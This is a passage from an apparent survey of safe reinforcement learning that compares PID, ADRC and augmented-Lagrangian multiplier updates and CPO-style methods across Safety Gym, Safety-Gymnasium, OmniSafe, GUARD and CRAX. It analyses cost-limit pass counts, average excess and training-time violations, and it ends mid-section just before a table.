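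In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, the simpler remedy of raising K_I made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, roughly as the toy model predicts, but it also lowered reward. Results from DoggoButton1 suggest why. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so many updates trained the agent almost only on reward or almost only on cost. Adding a proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady, and the agent could learn about reward at every update. In DoggoGoal2, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillation to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001. Reward remained relatively high for any K_I below 0.1, so the usable range of K_I spans about a factor of 1,000.

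Proportional control also lowered cost regret on all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried (PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoButton1 and DoggoGoal2), as long as K_I was below 0.1. Each setting's result is an average of four runs.

This is good evidence that damping works as the theory predicts, since the benefit appears across robots and a wide range of gains. It is weaker evidence about damping on the usual benchmark, because the clearest demonstrations use limits of 50 to 200, and a limit of 200 allows unsafe behaviour in a fifth of all steps. Stooke and colleagues also tuned the gains by hand.

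Gains that work on one task may fail on another just because the rewards are on a different scale. If every reward is ten times larger, the penalty must be ten times larger to balance it, and so must all three gains. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25, the learning curves were nearly identical. Without the rescaling, the curves differed dramatically.

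### The spread of training costs in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues compared the algorithms on a much larger set of 40 navigation and 6 velocity tasks. They sorted the episodic costs seen during training into bands around the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had more costs than CPO in both the "strongly unsafe" and "strongly safe" bands. PPO with a PID multiplier was strongly unsafe less often than PPO-Lagrangian and earned similar rewards during training.

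This pattern is what one would expect if the multiplier causes the swings and PID damps them. But counting costs by band doesn't show how they changed over time. A method that swings between very safe and very unsafe on every task would look the same as one that is consistently very safe on some tasks and very unsafe on others. The second possibility is plausible here, because PPO-Lagrangian's final costs ranged from zero on AntPush1 to 2.56 times the limit on AntCircle1.

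The PID version didn't end training within the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian. On the 20 navigation tasks with published final costs, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within the limit on 14 and the PID version's on 9. The PID version exceeded the limit on all five Circle tasks, by between 33% and 116%. On the six velocity tasks, the PID version was within the limit on all six and PPO-Lagrangian on five. Damping keeps the cost from swinging far past the limit, but it can't bring the cost down to the limit if the gains are too weak for the task.

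### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the PID rule with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from industrial control. ADRC treats everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost, such as noise and the agent's own learning, as one unknown disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier then cancels it.

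Once the algebra is done, the rule looks familiar:

λ = K_P·(x − r) + K_D·(x′ − r′) + K_I × (accumulated x − r) − r″

Here x is the cost and r is its target. This is a PID controller with two changes. First, the three gains depend on one another through the observer's speed ω: K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_D = k₂ + ω and K_I = ωk₁, where the user chooses k₁ and k₂. The algorithm recalculates ω during training from how abruptly the cost changes. Second, the target starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. With a starting cost of 75, a limit of 25 and the speed setting at 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 time units, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't accumulate the whole initial gap of 50 as an error, which would cause a large overshoot later.

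Zhang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves in OmniSafe, mostly with its default settings. (Two of them, Ji and Yang, also helped write OmniSafe.) They trained for 4 million steps on 12 tasks with five seeds and a limit of 25, and recorded the share of training episodes that cost more than the limit. These are the averages over the eight tasks with the Car and Racecar robots:

| Multiplier update | PPO: episodes over the limit | PPO: mean cost | TRPO: episodes over the limit | TRPO: mean cost |
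|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 71% | 54 | 59% | 37 |
| PID | 70% | 51 | 51% | 31 |
| ADRC | 46% | 32 | 37% | 24 |

With PPO, the PID rule was hardly better than gradient ascent. It lowered the share of violating episodes from 81% to 72% on RacecarGoal but raised it from 58% to 71% on RacecarPush. ADRC had the lowest share on all eight tasks with both algorithms. On the four tasks with the Ant robot, PPO and TRPO rarely exceeded the limit under any of the three rules, except on AntCircle. There, ADRC cut the share from 14% to zero with PPO and from 21% to 0.1% with TRPO.

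It is harder to tell how much of this comes from less oscillation, since a controller can also reduce the share of episodes over the limit by holding the average cost further below it. This seems to have happened on the Hopper velocity task. With TRPO, ADRC cut the share from 39% under PID to 0.9%, but the mean cost also fell from 24 to 12 and the reward fell by a quarter. The Swimmer task is better evidence for the controller itself, because the share fell from 35% to 11% while the mean cost fell only from 22.5 to 20.8 and the reward rose.

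The PID baseline may also have been weak. ADRC's formulas make K_P × K_D larger than K_I whenever k₁, k₂ and ω are positive. Zhang and colleagues set the baseline's K_P to 0.1 and both K_I and K_D to 0.01, so K_P × K_D was only a tenth of K_I. In their simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier, a PID controller with such gains is unstable and the swings in cost grow, though real training may not follow that model. When they raised K_D from 0.01 to 1 for PPO on CarPush, the share of violating episodes fell from 67% to 51%, but the mean cost stayed at about 35. On CarButton, the same change barely affected the share and raised the mean cost.

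ADRC's two changes, a moving target and adaptive gains, each seem to contribute. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the full method exceeded the cost limit in 33% of episodes and the PID baseline in 79%. Without the moving target, or with fixed gains, the figure was between 54% and 65%. But ADRC is also sensitive to its settings. With k₁ = 1 instead of the usual 0.1, PPO on CarPush exceeded the limit in 86% of episodes, more than with PID or gradient ascent. Separating the effect of the update rule from that of its gains takes far more runs than this. One comparison of gradient-ascent and PID updates used 2,480.

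With DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored past experience rather than only the latest batch, damping the multiplier often did not reduce violations. On CarButton, about 99% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit whichever rule set the multiplier. On CarCircle with DDPG, 52% of episodes exceeded it under both gradient ascent and ADRC, and 40% under PID.

### Augmented Lagrangians

Another way to add damping is to change the objective instead of the multiplier's update. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the excess. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, use one in a method called ALGD. For a state s and action a, it assigns the value

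−Q(s, a) + (max(0, λ + ρ·(Q_C(s, a) − h))² − λ²) / 2ρ

where Q and Q_C are the predicted future reward and cost, h is the limit and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. The policy favours actions with low values. The slope of this expression with respect to predicted cost is max(0, λ + ρ·(Q_C − h)), so that is the weight the cost receives. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1, an action predicted to exceed the limit by 3 gets a weight of 4, and one predicted to end 0.5 below it gets 0.5.

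This is a form of proportional control, since the weight depends on the accumulated λ plus a multiple of the current excess. Stooke and colleagues had already noted that squared penalties and proportional control damp the system in much the same way. But the squared penalty also brings in the curvature of the constraint, which can weaken the damping. ALGD applies the extra term to each action separately, while PID applies it to the average cost of the whole policy. ALGD still has only one λ, whereas some other methods train a network that outputs a multiplier for every state.

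ALGD's policy is a diffusion model. Most of the policies described so far choose actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If an agent could pass an obstacle on either side, that peak may end up in the middle. ALGD starts from random noise and refines it into an action over five steps, so it can favour both sides at once. Each step follows the slope of the Lagrangian, so a swinging multiplier directly disturbs the choice of actions.

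The most informative experiment compares the same diffusion method with and without the squared penalty. With the ordinary Lagrangian, λ kept oscillating and the agent repeatedly returned to actions with high reward and high cost. With the augmented Lagrangian, which adds the squared penalty, the cost reached the limit much sooner and λ settled at zero. The penalty still applies when λ is zero, because any action with a predicted cost above h gets a weight of ρ times the excess.

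Cheng and colleagues also compared ALGD with PPO-Lagrangian and several off-policy methods, running every baseline themselves with ten seeds. They used simplified versions of Safety Gym tasks and four velocity tasks. ALGD ended within the cost limit on every task, with competitive reward. They plot these results as curves but give no table of costs, so the size of the improvement can't be stated precisely. ALGD took nearly three times as long to train as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another algorithm that learns from stored experience, with an ordinary Lagrangian.

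Their proof that the squared penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged assumes that predicted cost is within the limit for every action that policy takes. This is stricter than the usual constraint, which limits only the average. Under the usual constraint, an optimal policy may exceed the limit in some states and make up for it in others, and the squared penalty would discourage that.

When Cheng and colleagues added the squared penalty to SAC, which uses a normal distribution, the results didn't consistently improve. They conclude that the diffusion policy is essential. But ADRC also did little for DDPG and TD3, and all three algorithms learn from old data, where errors in predicted cost tend to be larger. Changing how the multiplier is updated can't correct those errors, because the multiplier only sets how much weight the predictions get.

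## How often do trained policies end within the cost limit?

On velocity tasks, Lagrangian and trust-region methods usually finish training with an average cost within the limit. On navigation tasks, they finish above it more often than not in the two comparisons that cover the most algorithms, and many of the policies that do comply have learned to do very little. The contrast is clearest for CPO, which met the limit on all six velocity tasks in both comparisons, but on only 8 of 20 navigation tasks in one and none of 8 in the other.

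### The averages from Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm on all 18 constrained environments with three seeds, for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo. They reported averages, not how many tasks ended within the limit. The violation columns below use their normalised measure, where 0 means that no run ended over the limit and 1 means that the average excess matched unconstrained PPO's. Reward is shown as a fraction of PPO's.

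| Tasks | CPO: violation | CPO: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: violation | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.026 | 0.240 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| Point | 0.353 | 1.005 | 0.054 | 0.348 | 0.014 | 0.565 |
| Car | 0.361 | 0.794 | 0.004 | 0.373 | 0.022 | 0.374 |
| Doggo | 1.065 | 0.552 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.054 |

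Both Lagrangian methods ended with 2% or 3% of PPO's excess, and CPO with 59%. This was the reverse of the 2017 ranking.

The last 2% may be just noise. Suppose a policy's true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25, and the measured cost has a standard error of 4, a realistic figure for a batch of 30 episodes. Because the measure counts only errors above the limit, the average measured excess would be about 1.6. On a task where PPO exceeds the limit by 80, that alone gives a violation of 0.02. So the Lagrangian methods more or less kept to the limit, as Ray and colleagues concluded, but we can't tell from an average this small how many tasks ended with a policy slightly over it.

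CPO's score is far too large for that explanation. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. Part of the reason is that CPO builds on TRPO, and unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limit on these tasks by 1.5 times as much as PPO did. CPO's excess was about 30% smaller than TRPO's.

PPO-Lagrangian kept violation low with the Doggo robot but earned zero reward. Ordinary PPO learned to walk and do the tasks with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods earned a fair reward with the Point robot, which doesn't need to learn to walk, so the failure came from having to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. A plausible reason is that a robot that can't yet walk properly stumbles into hazards, so it learns from the penalty to stay still before it learns to walk.

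Crowded layouts had a similar effect. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell from 35% of PPO's to 13%, and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 51% to 15%. CPO's normalised violation also fell, from 0.757 to 0.428. The measure divides by PPO's own excess, which is much larger on level 2, so the fall doesn't mean that CPO handled the added hazards better.

### Pass counts in Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

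Two later comparisons give the average final cost on each task, so readers can count the tasks on which it is 25 or lower. Ji and colleagues published results for 20 level-1 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for that library, gives results after 10 million training steps for the same velocity tasks and 8 navigation tasks, half of them on level 2.

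The table below includes three methods not yet described. PCPO takes an ordinary TRPO step and then projects the policy back onto the set of policies predicted to meet the cost limit. FOCOPS solves the constrained trust-region problem without restricting the solution to policies the network can represent, then fits the network to that solution. CUP also projects the policy but uses only first derivatives.

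| Method | Safety-Gymnasium velocity (of 6) | Safety-Gymnasium navigation (of 20) | Of these, with at least half of PPO's reward | OmniSafe velocity (of 6) | OmniSafe navigation (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | – | – | – | 6 | 4 |
| RCPO | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
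| CPO | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| PCPO | 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| CUP | 6 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

On velocity tasks, 44 of 48 results are within the limit in Safety-Gymnasium and 51 of 54 in OmniSafe. On navigation tasks, the figures are 73 of 160 and 16 of 72. (OmniSafe also tested methods that track or enforce a cost budget within each episode, and most of those did better on navigation.)

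Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm met the limit on the velocity tasks, but their results include four exceptions. TRPO-Lagrangian ended well over the limit on Humanoid, at 2.38 times, and barely over it on HalfCheetah, at 1.01 times. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian ended at 1.11 times the limit and FOCOPS at 1.30 times.

OmniSafe reports the same failure on Humanoid, with a mean cost of 59.56, but this is probably not an independent observation. Dividing that cost by 25 gives 2.38, the figure in Ji and colleagues' results, and PPO's costs on all six velocity tasks also agree to the last printed digit. Much the same group built both libraries, and the two comparisons seem to share some runs. The failure may even come from a single run. OmniSafe gives a standard deviation of 117, and four runs ending with a cost near 1 and a fifth near 294 would produce that mean and standard deviation.

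PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but only 3 of 8 in OmniSafe, mostly because the two comparisons used different tasks. Only four navigation tasks appear in both, namely Goal and Button on level 1, each with Point and Car. In each comparison, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on two of those four tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on one and CPO on none. The results don't match exactly, since PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on CarButton1 in one comparison and on PointButton1 in the other. Implementations of the same algorithm can also differ considerably, but these results give no reason to think that one library is generally safer.

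The 16 tasks that only Safety-Gymnasium covers include eight with the legged robots Ant and Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on seven of these eight, but on six of those it earned at most 26% of PPO's reward. Across all eight safe methods, 61% of results with legged robots were within the limit, compared with 35% for Point, Car and Racecar. Legged robots are harder to control, so they most likely stay within the limit more often because they barely travel.

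### Staying within the limit by doing little

A robot can satisfy nearly any cost limit by standing still in an empty spot, so pass counts need to be reported with reward. PPO-Lagrangian passed on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks but earned at least half of PPO's reward on only three of them, all Circle tasks. On six it earned less than a tenth, and its reward on RacecarPush1 was negative. TRPO-Lagrangian met both standards, staying within the limit and earning at least half of PPO's reward, on the most tasks, 5 of 20. PPO with a PID multiplier passed on nine tasks but did not reach half of PPO's reward on any of them.

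Half of PPO's reward is an arbitrary standard, and on some tasks no safe policy may be able to reach it, because PPO earns some of its reward by driving through hazards. But results from other algorithms show that PPO-Lagrangian often lost more reward than the constraint required. On RacecarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 26% of PPO's reward with a cost of half the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 119% and was still within the limit. On RacecarPush1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was negative, while CPO earned 94% of PPO's reward with a cost of 13% of the limit.

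On the Button tasks, by contrast, only three of 24 results were within the limit, from eight safe methods each tested with the Point, Car and Racecar robots. Of those three, one earned 1% of PPO's reward, one earned zero, and one earned a negative reward. None of the methods learned to reach the right button while safely avoiding the gremlins and wrong buttons.

Some policies exceed the cost limit and still earn little reward. In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the limit but earned 78% of PPO's reward. In OmniSafe, it did similarly well only on the two easiest tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, where it was over the limit and earned 80% and 76% of PPO's reward. On the other six tasks, it was over the limit and earned less than 20%. On CarButton1, for example, CPO had an average cost of 38 and a reward of 0.8, compared with PPO's reward of 17.5. TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same cost as CPO on that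 task and a slightly negative reward.

### Why velocity tasks are easier

In a velocity task, slowing down always lowers the cost. A body that runs just above the speed limit incurs a cost of 1 on almost every step, and one that runs just below it incurs almost none, so a small reduction in speed takes the episodic cost from several hundred to nearly zero. A body at the permitted speed also still earns a good part of the reward that a faster one does. PPO-Lagrangian kept between 44% and 72% of PPO's reward on the six tasks, and the other methods mostly fell in a similar range.

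Navigation tasks have no such simple remedy, because hazards lie between the robot and its goals. The agent must learn to tell hazards from goals and steer around the hazards without giving up on the task. The layout also changes every episode, so the same policy may have a cost of zero in one episode and 80 in the next. This variation makes the average cost harder to estimate during training, and therefore harder to control.

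In OmniSafe's results, final costs vary more on navigation tasks than on velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's standard deviation is about 10 on a typical velocity task and 55 on a typical navigation task, while CPO's is about 6 and 16. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian counts as a failure because its mean cost of 25.8 is 0.8 over the limit. The standard deviation there is 35, so even if the figures came from 50 independent episodes, the standard error would be about 5, much larger than the 0.8 excess.

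A Lagrangian multiplier steers the cost towards the limit rather than a safe distance below it. On navigation tasks, even a method that kept its average cost exactly at the limit would measure slightly over it about half the time because of noise. On velocity tasks, many policies settle well below the limit of 25, so noise rarely affects whether they meet it. For example, CPO's final cost on Humanoid was 0.18.

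The sharp speed threshold makes velocity tasks easy, but it can also make failures large. An agent that settles at a speed slightly above the limit exceeds it at nearly every step, which may be what happened to TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid.

Velocity tasks are also harder for trust-region methods when several agents control the same body. Ji and colleagues published results for seven such tasks, including one in which two agents each move half of an ant's joints. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, met the cost limit on all seven, with a cost of almost zero on six. MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO, met the limit on three and exceeded it by 3% to 30% on the other four. CPO met the limit on every velocity task when one policy controlled the whole body. MACPO presumably does worse because its prediction of the next cost becomes less accurate when other agents change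 their behaviour at the same time.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

The choice of cost limit alone can decide how many policies pass. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the limit to zero for every method in *GUARD*, a suite they wrote partly because earlier ones offered few robots and algorithms. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022), for example, has only navigation tasks and supports four safe methods, including CPO. GUARD adds robot arms, a drone, several walking robots, and hazards called ghosts that move towards the robot. Its algorithms all build on TRPO and use the same small network, so that differences in results come from how each handles cost.

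They published results for 45 combinations of task, robot and hazard, with two seeds each. On the Goal task, no method reached a cost of zero with any of the nine robots. These are the average final costs per episode:

| Method | Eight static hazards | Eight ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| CPO | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.1 | 4.2 |

With a limit of 25, the result on the static hazards would be the opposite. Unconstrained TRPO's highest cost with any robot was 23.9, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs, so all three would pass with all nine robots. Counting passes would then not distinguish a safe algorithm from one that ignores cost.

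The costs are more informative, and they are consistent with the Safety Gym results. With static hazards, CPO kept 93% of TRPO's reward on average and removed 15% of its cost. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 61% of the reward and removed 60% of the cost, ending with a lower cost than CPO on seven of the nine robots. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern more broadly, with Lagrangian methods giving up reward for safety and CPO-based methods giving up safety for reward, most clearly with complicated robots.

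TRPO-Lagrangian is cautious partly because the cost limit is zero. Average cost can't be negative, so it never falls below the limit and the multiplier never decreases. The penalty keeps growing as long as the agent has any accidents.

CPO's result is harder to explain. With a limit of zero, practically every policy exceeds it, so CPO should have spent nearly all of training reducing cost. Yet with the Ant and Hopper robots it ended with a slightly higher cost than TRPO. Either the estimated cost gradients were so noisy that the steps didn't reduce cost as predicted, or the implementation differs from the published rule. Two seeds are also very few for comparing costs this close.

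### CRAX and longer training

PPO-Lagrangian had its best results on CRAX, the most recent of these suites. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe methods on eight CRAX tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. Because the simulation runs on a graphics processor, they could train each policy for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as OmniSafe used. PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and its cost on the other was 25.3.

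The table shows the number of passes for each of five methods. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the policy violates the limit, and CRPO switches between steps that improve reward and steps that reduce cost. The last column shows the number of combinations on which each method had the highest reward of all policies within the limit.

| Method | Navigation (of 9) | Locomotion and reaching (of 15) | Best reward within the limit (of 24) |
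|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| P3O | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| CRPO | 3 | 11 | 3 |

Navigation and locomotion results differ here too, though less sharply. CRPO's four failures outside navigation each involved a cost of 25 or more on reaching or running, whereas the Lagrangian methods stayed comfortably within the limit on every locomotion task. PPO-Lagrangian's costs on those tasks were 20 or less.

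Tomilin and colleagues made their navigation tasks harder than the originals, with denser hazards of mixed shapes and, in Push, a goal that moves at the higher levels, so easier tasks don't explain the better results. They warn against comparing scores on these tasks with those from Safety-Gymnasium. Longer training is a more likely reason, because it gives the multiplier time to settle. Training on 2,048 simulated copies at once should also make each estimate of the average cost far less noisy. The cost functions differ too. In CRAX, the cost of entering a round hazard grows with depth, so the agent can learn from a near miss, whereas in Safety Gym the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

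Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe for the latter, for 2 million steps with ten seeds. Both versions reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost that hovered around 25. Velocity results thus seem to carry over between suites, unlike navigation results.

Some of these passes are weak evidence that a method works well. Unconstrained PPO was also within the limit on three of the 24 combinations, so a method didn't need to handle constraints to pass there. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground, both Lagrangian methods were within the limit but earned a reward of 0.0. FOCOPS passed on every locomotion task, but on Humanoid Velocity it earned only 2% to 4% of PPO's reward. On the hardest level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O were both within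 the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7 and P3O earned 56.

The good results also depend on what the agent can observe. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual sensor readings with camera images on three level-1 navigation tasks, every method earned less reward, and the constrained methods no longer reliably stayed within the limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, with or without a constraint. With sensor readings, PPO-Lagrangian adapted well to limits of 15 and 35, though lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it.

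CRAX leaves open how CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian would do with 500 million steps, because Tomilin and colleagues tested neither.

### Pass counts and average excess

Methods can rank differently depending on whether one counts the tasks where they stay within the cost limit or measures how far their costs exceed it. The table below shows both measures for OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks. The last column gives the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit of 25, counting tasks within the limit as zero.

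| Method | Tasks at 25 or below | Tasks at 27 or below | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 4 | 9.9 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 2 | 3 | 6.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5 | 4.6 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |

PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit on one more task than TRPO-Lagrangian, but its excess cost is more than twice as large. TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly exceeded the limit on three tasks, with costs of 25.1, 26.0 and 26.8, while PPO-Lagrangian's failures include costs of 48 and 56. Raising the limit by 2 would put TRPO-Lagrangian ahead on both measures, and CPO would still fail every task.

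The number of passes and the average excess also rank the methods differently on the 20 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. CUP has the second-highest number of passes, 11, but also the second-largest average excess, 19.9, because it ended at more than five times the limit on CarButton1 and RacecarButton1. RCPO has 7 passes and a smaller average excess, 11.3. PPO-Lagrangian has the most passes and the smallest average excess, 5.7. CPO's average excess is 14.3.

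In CRAX, PPO with a PID multiplier has five failures and PPO-Lagrangian has one. All five have costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and the PID method's excess averages 0.17 over the 24 combinations. This difference is too small to justify choosing one method over the other, and a different set of seeds could easily change the number of failures.

Pass counts are least reliable when costs cluster around the limit, as they tend to with Lagrangian methods. The average excess is steadier in such cases, but a single very bad task can dominate it, and it doesn't show how many tasks exceeded the limit. CPO's navigation results in OmniSafe are poor by either measure. The ranking of the Lagrangian methods is much less certain, and so is the PID rule's effect on final cost. The rule lowered PPO-Lagrangian's average excess in OmniSafe from 9.9 to 6.6, but in Safety-Gymnasium the PID version's excess was about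 twice as large, at 12.2.

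## How much violation happens during training?

A policy that ends training within the cost limit may have violated it during much of training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, trained five safe algorithms for 10 million steps on the Hopper velocity task, with the usual cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a mean cost of 15 and CPO with 19, both within the limit. By then TRPO-Lagrangian had spent about 1.7 million steps above the permitted speed, and CPO about 1.2 million.

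Final policies can also have a higher cost than the training average. On PointGoal1, CPO's cost averaged about 10 per 1,000 steps over the whole run, but its final policies had a cost of 42.6. That final figure came from only ten episodes per run, and half of them had zero cost, so a few high-cost episodes account for most of it.

Training produces a long sequence of policies, but the standard constraint applies only to the last one. *SHAPO* therefore treats the total cost of all the policies during training as a separate quantity that safe exploration should minimise.

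### Cost rates in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues measured this total with the cost rate. The table gives each method's cost rate as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.646 |
| Level 1 | 0.299 | 0.336 | 0.725 |
| Level 2 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.566 |
| Point | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.514 |
| Car | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.545 |
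| Doggo | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.878 |

The Lagrangian methods had about a quarter of PPO's unsafe steps, and CPO had about two thirds. These fractions include cost within the limit, so they don't directly measure violations. If PPO's average cost is 100 per episode, a run with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode never exceeds the limit of 25, yet its fraction is 0.25, about the same as the Lagrangian methods'. If PPO's average cost is 399, as it was on CarButton1 in the runs of Ji and colleagues, a fraction of 0.245 means an average cost of 98 per episode, nearly four times the limit. CPO's fraction of 0.646 is easier to interpret, because it is consistent with an average cost of 25 only if PPO's average is no more than 39, and PPO averaged 48 even on PointGoal1.

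With the Doggo robot, the differences between methods depend on whether we compare final cost or cost rate. Unconstrained TRPO ended training 1.5 times as far over the cost limit as PPO, but its cost rate over the whole run was only 3% higher. CPO also ended slightly further over the limit than PPO, but its cost rate was 12% lower. TRPO's and CPO's costs probably rose late in training, once the robot could walk far enough to reach more hazards.

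High costs early in training can keep a run's average cost high even if the agent later becomes safe. Suppose a run on CarButton1 spends its first tenth at PPO's cost of 399 and the agent never does anything unsafe again. The final policy would have a cost of zero, but the run would still average about 40 per episode, above 25.

### What the permitted rate adds up to

Ray and colleagues count a training run as approximately satisfying the constraint if its cost rate is at the permitted 0.025. That rate allows 250,000 unsafe steps in a 10-million-step Point or Car run and 2.5 million in a 100-million-step Doggo run.

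On a real robot that acts 50 times a second, 10 million steps would take about 56 hours, and the robot would behave unsafely for 83 minutes of that time. Doggo's training would take 23 days, including 14 hours of unsafe behaviour.

The allowance grows with the length of training. At the same rate, a 500-million-step CRAX run could accumulate 12.5 million units of cost. The cost rate is useful for comparing algorithms, but the total matters more where each unsafe step may break something. There, an algorithm that learns in fewer steps has an advantage that the rate doesn't show.

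### Why the agent keeps making mistakes

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) points out that a Lagrangian method guarantees safety only once training has converged, because before then the current multiplier may lead to an unsafe policy. The paper concludes that the method may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

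Chow and colleagues saw CPO as an attempt to avoid this problem, since it applies the constraint at every update. Their own method also does this, starting from a policy that satisfies the limit and restricting each update so that the predicted cost stays within it. Like CPO's guarantee, though, theirs does not account for errors in the networks' predictions.

Later evidence on CPO is mixed. In Safety Gym, CPO had a much higher cost rate than either Lagrangian method on every group of tasks. Eckel and colleagues found that it had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks they tested and on all four levels of a small task of their own. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a navigation experiment in which CPO stayed safe during training, while a Lagrangian method violated constraints significantly whether its multiplier started at 0 or 4.

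The multiplier's settings may explain part of the disagreement. Eckel and colleagues started TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 0.001, so training began with almost no penalty on cost. CPO's low cost rate on PointGoal1 is less impressive than it looks because its final reward was slightly negative. A robot that never learns to reach its goals may have little reason to go near the hazards.

Ray and colleagues give a more general reason for violations during training, which is that methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO must keep experiencing unsafe events in order to learn about them. These methods are on-policy, meaning that they learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. They are also model-free, so they have no model of the world for working out what an action would do without trying it. If an agent becomes so careful that a whole batch contains no unsafe step, the batch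 has no examples of what causes cost but still shows which actions bring reward. Later updates can then push the agent back towards the hazards until it hits them again. The network that predicts cost retains some information from earlier mistakes, but it is trained on the same recent batches.

One possible remedy is to store old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, as off-policy methods do, but in practice that hasn't been enough. Eckel and colleagues tested three SAC-based off-policy methods, and all three had higher cost rates than both CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on each of the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the Hopper task, two of them exceeded the speed limit in more than 70% of steps. Their buffers held only the latest 500,000 steps, a twentieth of the run, so these agents also lost the data from their early mistakes. On the small task, the off-policy methods did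 about as well as CPO or somewhat worse, apart from one clearly better result.

*Constrained optimistic exploration*, a newer off-policy approach, directly limits the safety cost incurred while collecting data. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the agent departs from its current policy to explore, but departs less when the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Early in training, the agent has so little data that its predictions may be too poor for this to work. This problem is hard to avoid for any method that has to learn from experience what is dangerous.

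### Long violations and short ones

A cost rate can't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations are more harmful and teach the agent less about where the safe region ends. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
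2. In each rollout, meaning the episodes collected between two updates, take the highest of these values.
3. Split training into thirds, and in each third average the worst tenth of the rollouts.

A value of 0.20 means that in bad rollouts, the agent was continuously unsafe for a fifth of an episode. The next table compares cost rates over the whole run with EMCC in the last third of training. The first two methods are on-policy. SAC-Lagrangian uses a learned multiplier, SAC with a barrier uses a penalty that rises smoothly near the limit, and WCSAC (worst-case SAC) limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

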